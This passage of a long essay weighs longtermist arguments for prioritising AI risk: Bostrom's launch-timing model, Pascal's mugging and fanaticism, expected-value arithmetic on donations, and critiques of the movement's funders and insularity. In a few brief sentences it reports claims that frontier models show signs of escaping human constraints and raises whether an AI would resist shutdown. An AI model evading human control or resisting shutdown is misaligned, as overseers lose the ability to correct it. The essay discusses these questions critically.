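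In a more elaborate version, safety improves fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also thinks prioritising the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

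He does not treat this as a policy. A badly run pause might push AI development into military projects or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He also leaves the total view for future work.

### The same facts with later generations included

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already studied when humanity as a whole should launch AGI. If only humanity's survival matters, the best time is when another year of waiting would add as much risk from other dangers as it removes from AI. With Ord's estimate of 0.07% a year for those dangers, and AI risk still shrinking by 10% a year, that point comes when AI risk has fallen to about 0.7%. If AI risk starts at 20%, this takes about 32 years.

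Two people could therefore agree that AI is the greatest danger, that the risk today is 20% and that research will reduce it by a tenth each year, yet the longtermist would wait until the late 2050s to launch it while the other would launch in eight months. The longer wait depends on three decades of steady progress in safety research, which Bostrom does not expect. If that progress slowed sooner, longtermists would also have to accept a higher risk. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity.

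The disagreement also affects what safety research achieves. Suppose a breakthrough halves today's risk from 50% to 25%. People who follow Bostrom's basic model will still wait until the risk falls to 19% before launching, but they will launch about six and a half years earlier. People alive today gain a great deal, but humanity's chance of having a future barely changes. Binder similarly warned that developers who care only about their own survival should accept larger gambles, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk.

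Bostrom's eight-month figure assumes a death rate of 2.5% a year, which he chose so that people would have 40 years left on average, but the true rate is about 0.75%. With that rate, his formula has people who start from a 20% risk wait about 11 years. This is too long, because the death rate of today's population would rise as it aged, but for the first few years 0.75% is much more accurate than 2.5%. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has a better case for waiting than his table suggests.

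### Whose preferences count?

Readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* mostly disputed its premises. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that besides long and pleasant lives, existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that people care about their parents as well as their children, so concern for relatives roughly cancels out. But this covers only relatives who are already alive, and nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

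A reader who rebuilt the model showed that concern for future generations well short of full longtermism can be enough to reject a rushed launch. In the case with a 20% initial risk and 10% yearly progress in reducing it, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations would accept 1,008 expected years instead of 1,120. The launch would then move from eight months away to 11 years away, when the risk would be about 6%.

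Another reader objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out as a result. Bostrom replied that he endorsed the person-affecting view only as one of several perspectives a sensible person might consider. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

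In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom says this defence lets Bostrom argue for haste without taking responsibility for it. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, and Haggstrom thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. This is the best objection to the surgery analogy because it applies even if every number in the model is right.

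The model also gives everyone the same treatment. If only one person in a hundred received it, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be

$$0.99\times 40+0.01\times 1400=53.6\ \text{years}$$

and the 97% limit would drop to about 25%. The other 99 would be risking their lives for nothing.

Superintelligence is not the only possible route to longer lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in ordinary longevity medicine would justify waiting longer before launching it, and he tests a case where death rates fall sharply before the launch, but he never estimates how likely that is. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended an economic model that weighs growth from AI against extinction. Allowing for growth without AI made high risks harder to justify.

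### Choices besides the launch date

Longtermist premises matter most when a disaster would leave survivors. Suppose one project cuts the chance of a pandemic that kills 99% of people by one percentage point, and another cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth of a point. The first saves 79 million expected lives and the second eight million, so the first is better if only people alive today count. If the pandemic's survivors would fully rebuild civilisation, the second becomes better once future generations together count for about nine times as much as the present one.

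In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) uses the term "equivalence views" for positions on which extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. Someone with such a view can still fear AI more than anything else, but the possibility that it might hunt down the last survivors gives them less reason to rank it above pandemics. Shelters for a few thousand people would also lose most of their appeal.

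Bostrom's model likewise gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as the certain death of 97% of people. One reader called it horrible to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and thought a 97% chance of killing everyone was even worse, since it would probably leave nobody to rebuild. Bostrom said that life expectancy breaks even at a 97% risk, but that he didn't consider that risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed.

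Lock-in that comes soon matters with or without longtermist premises. A group that used AI to seize power in the 2030s would rule over people alive today, which gives those people enough reason to prevent it. If a regime became cruel only in 2150, whether that matters without longtermist premises depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view Bostrom described in 2003 covered both existing people and those who will come to exist, so it would count the regime's future victims. In 2026 he considered only existing people, who would have died long before 2150 unless superintelligence had extended their lives.

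Bostrom's timing paper leaves out digital minds as too "arcane", but the person-affecting view does not exclude them. If an AI system running today can suffer, it is an existing individual, and people can want to protect it without caring about the far future. The view removes the case for creating vast numbers of happy digital minds, and much of the value that MacAskill sees in a better future. Many people who see no duty to create happy beings still think it wrong to create miserable ones, so some of the concern about s-risks would remain.

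Patient saving depends more clearly on longtermism. A fund that pays out in 200 years can't help anyone alive today, barring the life extension that Bostrom hopes for. For now this hardly affects AI donors, because if transformative AI is near, there is reason to spend soon with or without longtermist premises.

Most of what AI safety funders now pay for can be justified without longtermist premises. This includes research on alignment, computer security, tests of dangerous abilities and work against AI-enabled coups. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) suggests that heavy spending on AI safety could be worthwhile for the sake of existing lives alone. A short pause to test a finished system also makes sense for people alive today if the tests can reduce the risk quickly. Justifying a pause of several decades usually requires concern for later generations,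 unless the danger is extreme or people have another way to stay alive while they wait.

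## Is the argument a bet on tiny probabilities?

Longtermists can justify waiting decades for superintelligence because they multiply a change in risk by the number of people who might ever live. If that number is large enough, even a tiny change in risk outweighs almost every other consideration. Critics reply that anyone who reasons this way could be persuaded to do almost anything.

### The mugger's offer

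Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ people. Each added arrow makes the number vastly larger. With two arrows it is $3^{27}$, or about 7.6 trillion, and with three it is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high.

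The stranger is almost certainly lying. But on one standard way of turning Occam's razor into mathematics, a claim that takes $K$ bits to describe starts with a probability of about $2^{-K}$. If the threat concerns $N$ people, the expected number of deaths is

$$2^{-K}\times N$$

Another arrow adds only a few bits to $K$ but makes $N$ unimaginably larger, so a mugger can always name a number that outweighs the five dollars. Yudkowsky had no solution. He said he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he feared that an AI built to follow the formula would hand over the money.

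Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into a bargain in a short dialogue, also called *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain is

$$10^{18}\times 10^{-16}-1=99\ \text{happy days}$$

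and he gives up the wallet. The philosopher Blaise Pascal's original wager offered an infinite reward in heaven, and many people blame its strange conclusion on the mathematics of infinity. Everything in Bostrom's version is finite.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a better defence. He gives the mugger perhaps a one-in-a-thousand chance of repaying him tenfold, but a far lower chance of repaying him 2,000-fold, because he doubts the man has that much money. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes a general version of this defence, in which the probability that someone can affect $N$ people falls as $N$ rises. If it falls in proportion, bigger promises don't raise the expected gain. But this rule also counts against longtermists' belief that people alive now can affect trillions of others.

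### Yudkowsky disowns the argument

Yudkowsky meant the mugging as an example of reasoning gone wrong, yet some supporters of his institute, MIRI, used much the same reasoning to raise money for it, as Karnofsky complained in 2012. Later, when someone told Yudkowsky that a video supporting the institute relied on odds of 1 in 2,000, he commented on LessWrong, three times in capitals, that "Pascal's Wager is defined by low probabilities not by large payoffs." He promised to distance MIRI from the video if it gave those odds as a best estimate of the chance that Friendly AI would save the world, because he did not take on long-term projects at such odds.

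The video turned out to be more optimistic. It multiplied the chances that somebody eventually builds advanced AI (80%), that such AI would kill everyone without safeguards (80%), that people manage to create the safeguards (40%) and that current work is the reason they manage it (30%):

$$0.8\times 0.8\times 0.4\times 0.3\approx 7.7\%$$

Yudkowsky doubted some of the inputs but pointed out that sensible people start internet companies at odds of about 7%.

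He has given two reasons for not arguing from tiny probabilities. The first is that some ways of reducing existential risk have at least a moderate chance of working, and these should be funded first. The second is that people who say their case holds however small the probability is make themselves insensitive to evidence about its size.

A reader replied that Yudkowsky was using the wrong probability. Donors should consider the chance that humanity survives if they fund this particular organisation and dies if they don't, and the reader could not see how anyone could put that at 30%. Yudkowsky's comment had already anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each extra dollar adds only a tiny amount to the chance of success, and that this is Pascal's wager only if the whole effort has a tiny chance of succeeding.

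### Two probabilities

Defenders of AI safety usually reply that the risk is large. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people in the field how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade and getting answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%. Nobody said that the chance was one in a sextillion but the stakes made up for it. People who choose to work on AI safety will tend to give high figures, but *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) cites a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%, which isn't tiny either.

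This is a good answer to critics who think a catastrophe is wildly improbable. It does not answer the reader who asked about the donor. If $r$ is the probability of catastrophe and $f$ is the fraction of it that one person's effort removes, the chance that the effort makes the difference is

$$r\times f$$

and a large $r$ is no guarantee against a minute $f$.

For a full-time researcher the result is still fairly ordinary. Suppose that the risk is 10% and that the roughly 1,000 people who work on alignment and control together remove a tenth of it. An equal share for each is

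$$\frac{0.10\times 0.10}{1{,}000}=\frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

According to Greaves and MacAskill, cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't generally consider it fanatical for a cyclist to wear a helmet. The researcher's chance of making the difference is ten times as large, though the work takes a career.

### What $100 buys

Donors face much longer odds. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, which they consider highly conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The cut in risk is then 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. If smaller gifts have proportional effects, $100 buys

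$$0.001\times 0.01\times\frac{\$100}{\$1\ \text{billion}}=10^{-12}$$

Greaves and MacAskill multiply this one-in-a-trillion chance by three estimates of the number of future lives. They compare the results with distributing mosquito nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Estimate | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | $10^{24}$ | 1 trillion |
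| Low | $10^{18}$ | 1 million |
| Restricted | $10^{14}$ | 100 |

Even the restricted estimate puts AI safety at 4,000 times the value of mosquito nets. That estimate assumes that humanity never leaves Earth, never creates digital minds and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species.

The larger estimates bring in another small probability. Greaves and MacAskill explain that one can reach the low estimate with a one-in-a-billion chance that people settle the solar system, where $10^{27}$ could live. For someone who holds that view, the chance that $100 saves *that* future is

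$$10^{-9}\times 10^{-12}=10^{-21}$$

which is 100,000 times smaller than the chance Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger. Greaves and MacAskill themselves think settling space is far likelier than one in a billion, but their low estimate is supposed to reassure people who don't.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their figure for AI safety spending rests on judgement alone. The critical essay *Against longtermism* quotes an earlier version of their paper, in which they simply supposed the cut in risk of 0.001 percentage points and assumed a quadrillion future lives. The 2021 version keeps the cut and raises the main estimate of future lives a billionfold. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it, so a billion dollars was more than 30 years of its grants. Funders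 now give far more, so another billion would probably achieve less.

Greaves and MacAskill consider how the argument could fail. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.001%, a billion dollars removes only 0.001% of that risk, and the restricted estimate of the future is right, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than it would if spent on mosquito nets. They find that combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

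### Fanaticism and its rivals

In decision theory, *fanaticism* is the view that any sure good is worse than even a tiny chance of a large enough good. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate it with a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die.

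Most people would save the 1,000. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found an argument that makes this choice hard to defend. Start with the certain rescue, then offer a trade that lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value and makes the number of people saved ten times as large. That seems an excellent trade, and so does the same trade again. After about 2,750 of them the chance of success is

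$$0.99^{2750}\approx 10^{-12}$$

and the person has traded a certain rescue for a one-in-a-trillion gamble.

There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept the gamble, which is fanaticism. The second is to refuse one of the trades and hold that, at that step, no prize, however large, makes up for a very slight loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The third is to accept every trade but deny that the last gamble is better than the first rescue, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

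Timidity has strange consequences. One simple way to be timid is to cap total value, so that each extra happy life adds less as the total approaches the cap. The value of saving someone today then depends on how many happy lives there have been elsewhere, perhaps in ancient Egypt or a distant galaxy. An archaeologist's discovery could change how much good we should expect a donation to AI safety to do. The *Paper summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's article defends them by citing the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, who argues that avoiding fanaticism creates worse problems than accepting it.

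Another way to avoid it is to treat every probability below some threshold, say one in a billion, as zero. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10,000 donation has one chance in ten billion of preventing catastrophe, so under this rule it is worthless. But if 100,000 people each give $10,000, their billion dollars has one chance in 100,000, well above the threshold, so the same donations count when they are considered together. The result also depends on how people describe a danger. If a 10% risk could come about in a billion equally likely ways, each way has a probability of one in ten billion, and someone who considered them separately would ignore the whole risk.

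Fanaticism also has problems, as Balfour shows in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. The mugger meets Pascal's descendant in a pub and asks for a pint of beer. He doesn't claim magic powers. He relies only on plausible claims about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. If $10^{24}$ lives are at stake and buying him the pint has one chance in $10^{20}$ of averting extinction, buying it would save 10,000 lives in expectation.

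Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the most plausible ways their argument could fail. They tentatively conclude that it does not defeat the argument, because a society that spends a billion dollars on a one-in-100,000 chance seems prudent to them. They are less sure about individual donors but suspect that people's intuitions about very small probabilities are unreliable. If so, that is an equally good reason to distrust anyone's estimates of very small probabilities, including one in a trillion.

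### Votes, seat belts and aircraft parts

People do act on small chances for good reasons. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* uses the example of voting. In an election with $n$ voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly $k/n$, where $k$ is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. If the better party would make each of the $n$ people better off by an amount $b$, the expected benefit of one vote is

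$$\frac{k}{n}\times n\times b = k\,b$$

If a better election result would bring each person $1,000, a vote for it has a total expected value of $1,000 to $10,000, however large the electorate. Anyone who ignored chances below one in a million could not justify voting in an election with more than ten million voters.

This is a good argument against setting the threshold at one in a million, but it does little to support one in a trillion. Researchers can check how often elections are close because there have been many of them, but they have no similar record of how often a billion dollars prevents an AI catastrophe.

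Another difference is that safety engineers can often be surer than AI safety researchers that their work will save lives. Suppose a better part cuts each flight's chance of crashing by one in ten million. It will almost certainly make no difference to any given passenger, but across ten million flights a year it prevents about one crash, so its designer can be nearly sure of having saved lives. AI safety researchers have no such assurance if superintelligence arrives only once. They are more like an engineer at a single nuclear reactor, who is right to take precautions even though they will probably never matter.

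Greaves and MacAskill's smallest everyday example is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion. They concede that people may buckle up for other reasons. By their figures, a $10,000 donation to AI safety has a tenth of that chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk of catastrophe is Ord's 10% instead of 0.1%, and money still removes the same fraction of it, the donation's chance is ten times that of the seat belt. The size of the risk is therefore relevant to the charge of fanaticism, but does not settle whether the charge is right.

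### Three corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad thinks longtermists' calculations are wrong even before the question of fanaticism arises. His blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) starts with a claim by Bostrom that lowering existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In his paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that such estimates mishandle risk over time, other dangers and population.

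A millionth of a percentage point sounds trivial, but it matters which risk somebody is lowering. Suppose it is the risk that humanity fails to last another billion years, or $10^7$ centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity needs a risk per century $r$ such that

$$(1-r)^{10^7}=10^{-8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\approx 1.8\times 10^{-6}$$

The risk in every century would have to be about 90,000 times lower than Ord estimates it is in this one. Greaves and MacAskill mostly avoid this problem because they discuss lowering near-term risk.

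They are more exposed to the other two. Preventing one catastrophe leaves the rest in place, and unless the time of perils ends, those will probably cut the future short. Longtermists also tend to assume that population will grow to whatever the Earth or the galaxy can support, whereas many demographers expect it to peak and decline. If ten billion people live in the coming century and each later century has half as many as the one before, the total is

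$$10+5+2.5+\dots=20\ \text{billion people}$$

At one chance in a trillion, $100 then saves 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than mosquito nets do.

Population models also affect how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) challenge the usual view that it is far worse in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad edited with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. If population always grows or shrinks at a fixed percentage rate, a disaster that kills 99% of people also makes every later generation 99% smaller, so extinction would remove only the remaining 1%. The usual view depends on the population recovering to its old size.

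One reader of Thorstad's work objected that these are disputable assumptions about the future, not mistakes in moral mathematics. That is a fair criticism of the title, but wrong assumptions can inflate an estimate as much as arithmetic errors can.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gave a more ambitious reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that Thorstad's corrections might shrink the value of the future by a few factors of ten, but that some estimates put the number of possible future lives at $10^{52}$. Humanity also has some chance of reaching lasting safety, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vastly larger population would outweigh every correction. The arithmetic works, but it defends the longtermist estimate the way Bostrom's mugger defends his offer, by answering each doubt with a larger number.

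### An argument that can lose

The mugger's victim can't justify refusing to pay, however small they think the chance is that the mugger is honest. We can test the case for AI safety in the same way, by asking how small a donor's chance of preventing catastrophe would have to be before mosquito nets did more good.

| Lives at stake | Chance per $100 at which nets do equally well |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 1 in 320 billion |
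| $10^{14}$ | 1 in 4 quadrillion |
| $10^{18}$ | 1 in $4\times 10^{19}$ |
| $10^{24}$ | 1 in $4\times 10^{25}$ |

Greaves and MacAskill put the chance at one in a trillion. For someone who counts only people alive today, that is close enough to the break-even point that evidence about the research could determine whether AI safety or mosquito nets ranks higher. For someone who accepts $10^{24}$ future lives, AI safety would still rank higher if the work were 40 trillion times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose. No realistic discovery about AI safety could change that person's ranking, so the comparison with the mugger is fair in their case.

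The probability is equally small in both cases, so a small probability alone does not make an argument Pascalian. A donor who cares about present people makes a small contribution to a large project with a known number of lives at stake, much as a voter does. Roughly the same is true of donors who give future generations a few times the weight of the present one.

The case for government spending relies even less on enormous numbers. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that their proposed programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least one in a thousand. They warn that the longtermist argument goes too far, because it would require society to keep reducing existential risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and no democratic government could adopt such a policy. Under their cost-benefit test, a government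 should stop spending once another dollar of prevention is worth less than a dollar to its citizens.

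## Do founders, funders and a closed community explain the result?

Some critics think AI risk is the top longtermist priority less because of the arithmetic than because of who started the movement, who funds it, or whom its members listen to. Critics often treat these as a single explanation, but each predicts something different.

### Transhumanists and their agenda

In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman (2023) calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits. In the 1990s the best-known transhumanists were the Extropians, libertarians who distrusted government and wanted superintelligent machines, space colonies and an end to ageing. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies to win public support by stressing safety and fairness. Gleiberman thinks warnings about existential risk helped to win that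 support, and that effective altruists then led donors in stages from mosquito nets to AI.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that the pursuit of AGI can be traced back to twentieth-century eugenics through seven overlapping movements. The acronym lists them: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres would prefer researchers to build testable systems with a defined purpose.

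The history is mostly accurate. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg all wrote on the Extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky later published on the blogs *Overcoming Bias* and LessWrong, and these were the writings Karnofsky most associated with the people who introduced him to AI risk in 2007. Beard and Torres also argue in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that a transhumanist outlook unified the study of existential risk in the 2000s.

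The founders' tastes explain why AI was a candidate, but not why it beat the others. If they explained the ranking, the rest of the transhumanist agenda should have risen too. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned to cure ageing, made the same kind of pitch as the Singularity Institute. He argued that no other work could save as many lives, because over 100,000 people a day die of causes that almost never kill the young. Yet ageing is not among the core problems on 80,000 Hours' 2026 list. Gleiberman finds $8.3 million of Open Philanthropy grants for one scientist's anti-ageing research, about a fortieth of the $336 million that Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety between 2017 and 2024. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom put at the top of his list of dangers in 2002, has almost vanished from the discussion. The obvious difference between AI and these other causes is that AI kept improving.

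The $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 also seems to count against the "Trojan horse" explanation. A movement that cared about malaria only as a way to recruit people to work on AI risk would have had little reason to commit so much, long after AI risk had become a respectable concern.

Gleiberman also argues that warning about AI promotes it, because the warnings make its arrival seem inevitable. Some evidence fits this argument. Bostrom said in 2015 that never developing machine intelligence would be "a huge tragedy", and Karnofsky worried in 2016 that regulation would slow down useful systems. But Yudkowsky was not promoting AI when he wrote in *Time* in 2023 that a pause was not enough and that the world should shut down AI development.

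Gleiberman is more persuasive about effects than about motives. Donors can speed up a technology they sincerely fear. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models.

### What the money can explain

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), attributes the movement's success to its compatibility with the economic system that made its donors rich. Torres argues in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) that longtermism excuses wealthy people from worrying much about poverty or climate change. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), from the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that an AI company has little to lose by talking about superintelligence, because its profits are safe if people keep control of the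 technology and no longer matter if they don't.

AI safety work depends on a few large funders. Coefficient Giving supplied most of the AI safety grants that Manifund counted in 2025, and Gleiberman names fourteen organisations working on AI or existential risk that received money from Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn or FTX. The same person could also have ties to both the funder and the recipient. MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and advised both Longview Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The fund committed $14 million to the Centre and $15 million to Longview.

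However, if donors had set the agenda, they should have believed in it first, and the largest one did not. Karnofsky was sceptical for years while people with very little money tried to persuade him. When 80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, the whole field was spending only about $10 million a year. Tallinn fits the critics' account better because he backed the cause early, but the institute he funded already existed. Money explains how the field grew so fast and why some groups that worked on other risks now work on AI, but it does not explain the original choice well.

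The argument about profits has a similar limit. Vague talk of superintelligence may do a company no financial harm, but some of the people who worry most about AI demand that companies stop building superintelligence, and a company that did so would lose nearly everything.

### Friends, housemates and reviewers

Some of the best evidence for the charge of insularity comes from Karnofsky himself. Writing for Open Philanthropy in 2016, he disclosed that he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved there from the Future of Humanity Institute toejoin Open Philanthropy's staff. He considered his changing social circle a real but "relatively minor" influence. He had once suspected that he and effective altruists both overrated arguments phrased in a style they enjoyed. By then he was more inclined to trust arguments that attracted effective altruists' attention, and he wanted to fund their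 community's growth, with Beckstead in charge of the grants.

A funder creates a feedback loop when it takes a community's interest in a subject as a sign that the subject matters, then pays for the community to expand. Karnofsky listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations and sensibly looked for critics outside the movement. But Daniel Dewey, whose contacts he cited as one of Open Philanthropy's advantages in AI, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI.

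Leaders also seem to have moved before ordinary members. One former member recalls that people worried about AI won over other prominent figures one by one from about 2015, and that there was gossip that some at the Centre for Effective Altruism saw global poverty as a way to draw people towards AI. This person was watching from a distance and had stopped following closely, so the gossip is weak evidence. There is better evidence that leaders moved first, because global health still ranked clearly first in the 2015 members' survey. Leaders may simply have had more time to think, but members who changed their minds because they trusted them added no independent judgement.

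*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, is the fullest academic version of the charge. The criticism came partly from inside, since Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute when they released the paper. They argue that the study of existential risk rests on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, the total view and strong longtermism. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and even fewer people hold the total view. This matters because, under Bostrom's definition of existential risk, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years and still have suffered an existential catastrophe if it never developed advanced technology.

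The later version of *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) explains how such a field might come to favour AI. Researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone need a complete story about how it would happen. Climate scientists have data that limit the stories they can tell, but nobody has data on superintelligence, so it is easier to imagine it killing everyone. This is a plausible bias, and it should make people wary of comparing Ord's estimate for AI with his estimate for climate change. It cannot be the whole explanation, because nanotechnology offered equally complete stories and stopped being a priority, while engineered pandemics, which have to obey known biology, stayed near the top of the list.

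Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of what humanity should become. They want risk researchers to examine how hazards combine with weak infrastructure and bad government, and they want the public to help decide which dangers are worth accepting. They would also take moratoria more seriously. A 1976 treaty against weather warfare seems to have curtailed research on such weapons, some evidence that states can hold back a technology.

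The paper's reception became evidence too. In a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*, Cremer said that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and that some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication because they feared losing grants. She did not know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill replied by offering to help fund criticism, and a commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy said that the people who predicted its displeasure had not been speaking on its behalf. Other readers thought the paper attacked too many things at once and relied more on assertion than argument.

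Those replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions, but less so about self-censorship, because researchers who rely on one source of money may keep quiet even if it would never punish them. *Doing EA Better* (2023), published anonymously, calls the movement "relatively homogenous, hierarchical, and insular". *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* complains that grantmakers have similar backgrounds and fund few deep critiques. A reader replied under that post that no movement would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt, as Crary does. That is fair, and it means that the strongest objections may never get the months of paid work that went into the case for AI. Karnofsky changed his mind largely because he could not find a good rebuttal, but the lack of one is weaker evidence when a field funds little work on rebuttals.

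### Did outsiders reach the same conclusion?

Many people outside the longtermist community used to dismiss AI risk, but some of the most eminent have changed their minds, which would be surprising if the belief came only from within the community. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio began warning about human extinction the same year. Neither needed longtermists' money or approval. LeCun saw the same systems improve and dismissed the fear, so expertise in the technology does not settle whether the fear is justified.

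Hinton and Bengio also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which organised it, is on Gleiberman's list of funded groups. That funding may explain why the statement existed, but it hardly explains why Hinton signed it. The statement was a single sentence, though, and gave no probability, so a signatory could think the danger was unlikely and still want governments to prepare for it.

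Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, have repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, most recently for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents imagine that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

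| Survey year | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Want society to prioritise AI safety research more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 48% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The median did not move in seven years, even though AI improved enormously and support for safety research grew.

The numbers are less reliable than they look. In 2023, some respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5%. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to occur, so it cannot be more likely. Most of the people invited did not reply, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take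 part. AI Impacts is also on Gleiberman's list.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that such surveys can establish whether AI is an existential risk. They add that Ord drew on one for his own estimate, so the survey and his 10% are not independent confirmations. Still, the median among thousands of researchers is half of Ord's figure, and it should be close to zero if concern were confined to one small community.

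How much this agreement is worth depends on whether people reached it separately. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to accept the argument if it is sound as if it is not. Ten experts who examine it independently and accept it multiply the odds that it is sound by

$$2^{10}=1{,}024$$

If all ten merely trusted the same persuasive book, their agreement is worth little more than one expert's, and the odds only about double.

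Outside experts' support was only partly independent of this community. Stuart Russell, whose support impressed Karnofsky, had cited Yudkowsky in the 2009 edition of his textbook, so he already knew of the question. Hinton had probably also encountered the argument long before 2023, but he changed his mind because of progress in systems he understood better than almost anyone, and philanthropists had not arranged that progress.

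Official concern has also spread far beyond Silicon Valley. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. "Intelligence explosion" is I. J. Good's phrase, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom made popular, so the idea clearly spread. But longtermist donors do not fund *Qiushi*, and it has little reason to flatter American billionaires. The essay is therefore useful evidence against the funder explanation, but weaker evidence about the risk, because the party has its own reasons for wanting control over powerful technology.

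### What an idea's origin can show

Whether an AI system would resist being switched off does not depend on who first suggested it, since extropians could be right for bad reasons and even a perfectly representative citizens' assembly could be wrong. Anyone who can check the argument directly does not need to consider its history.

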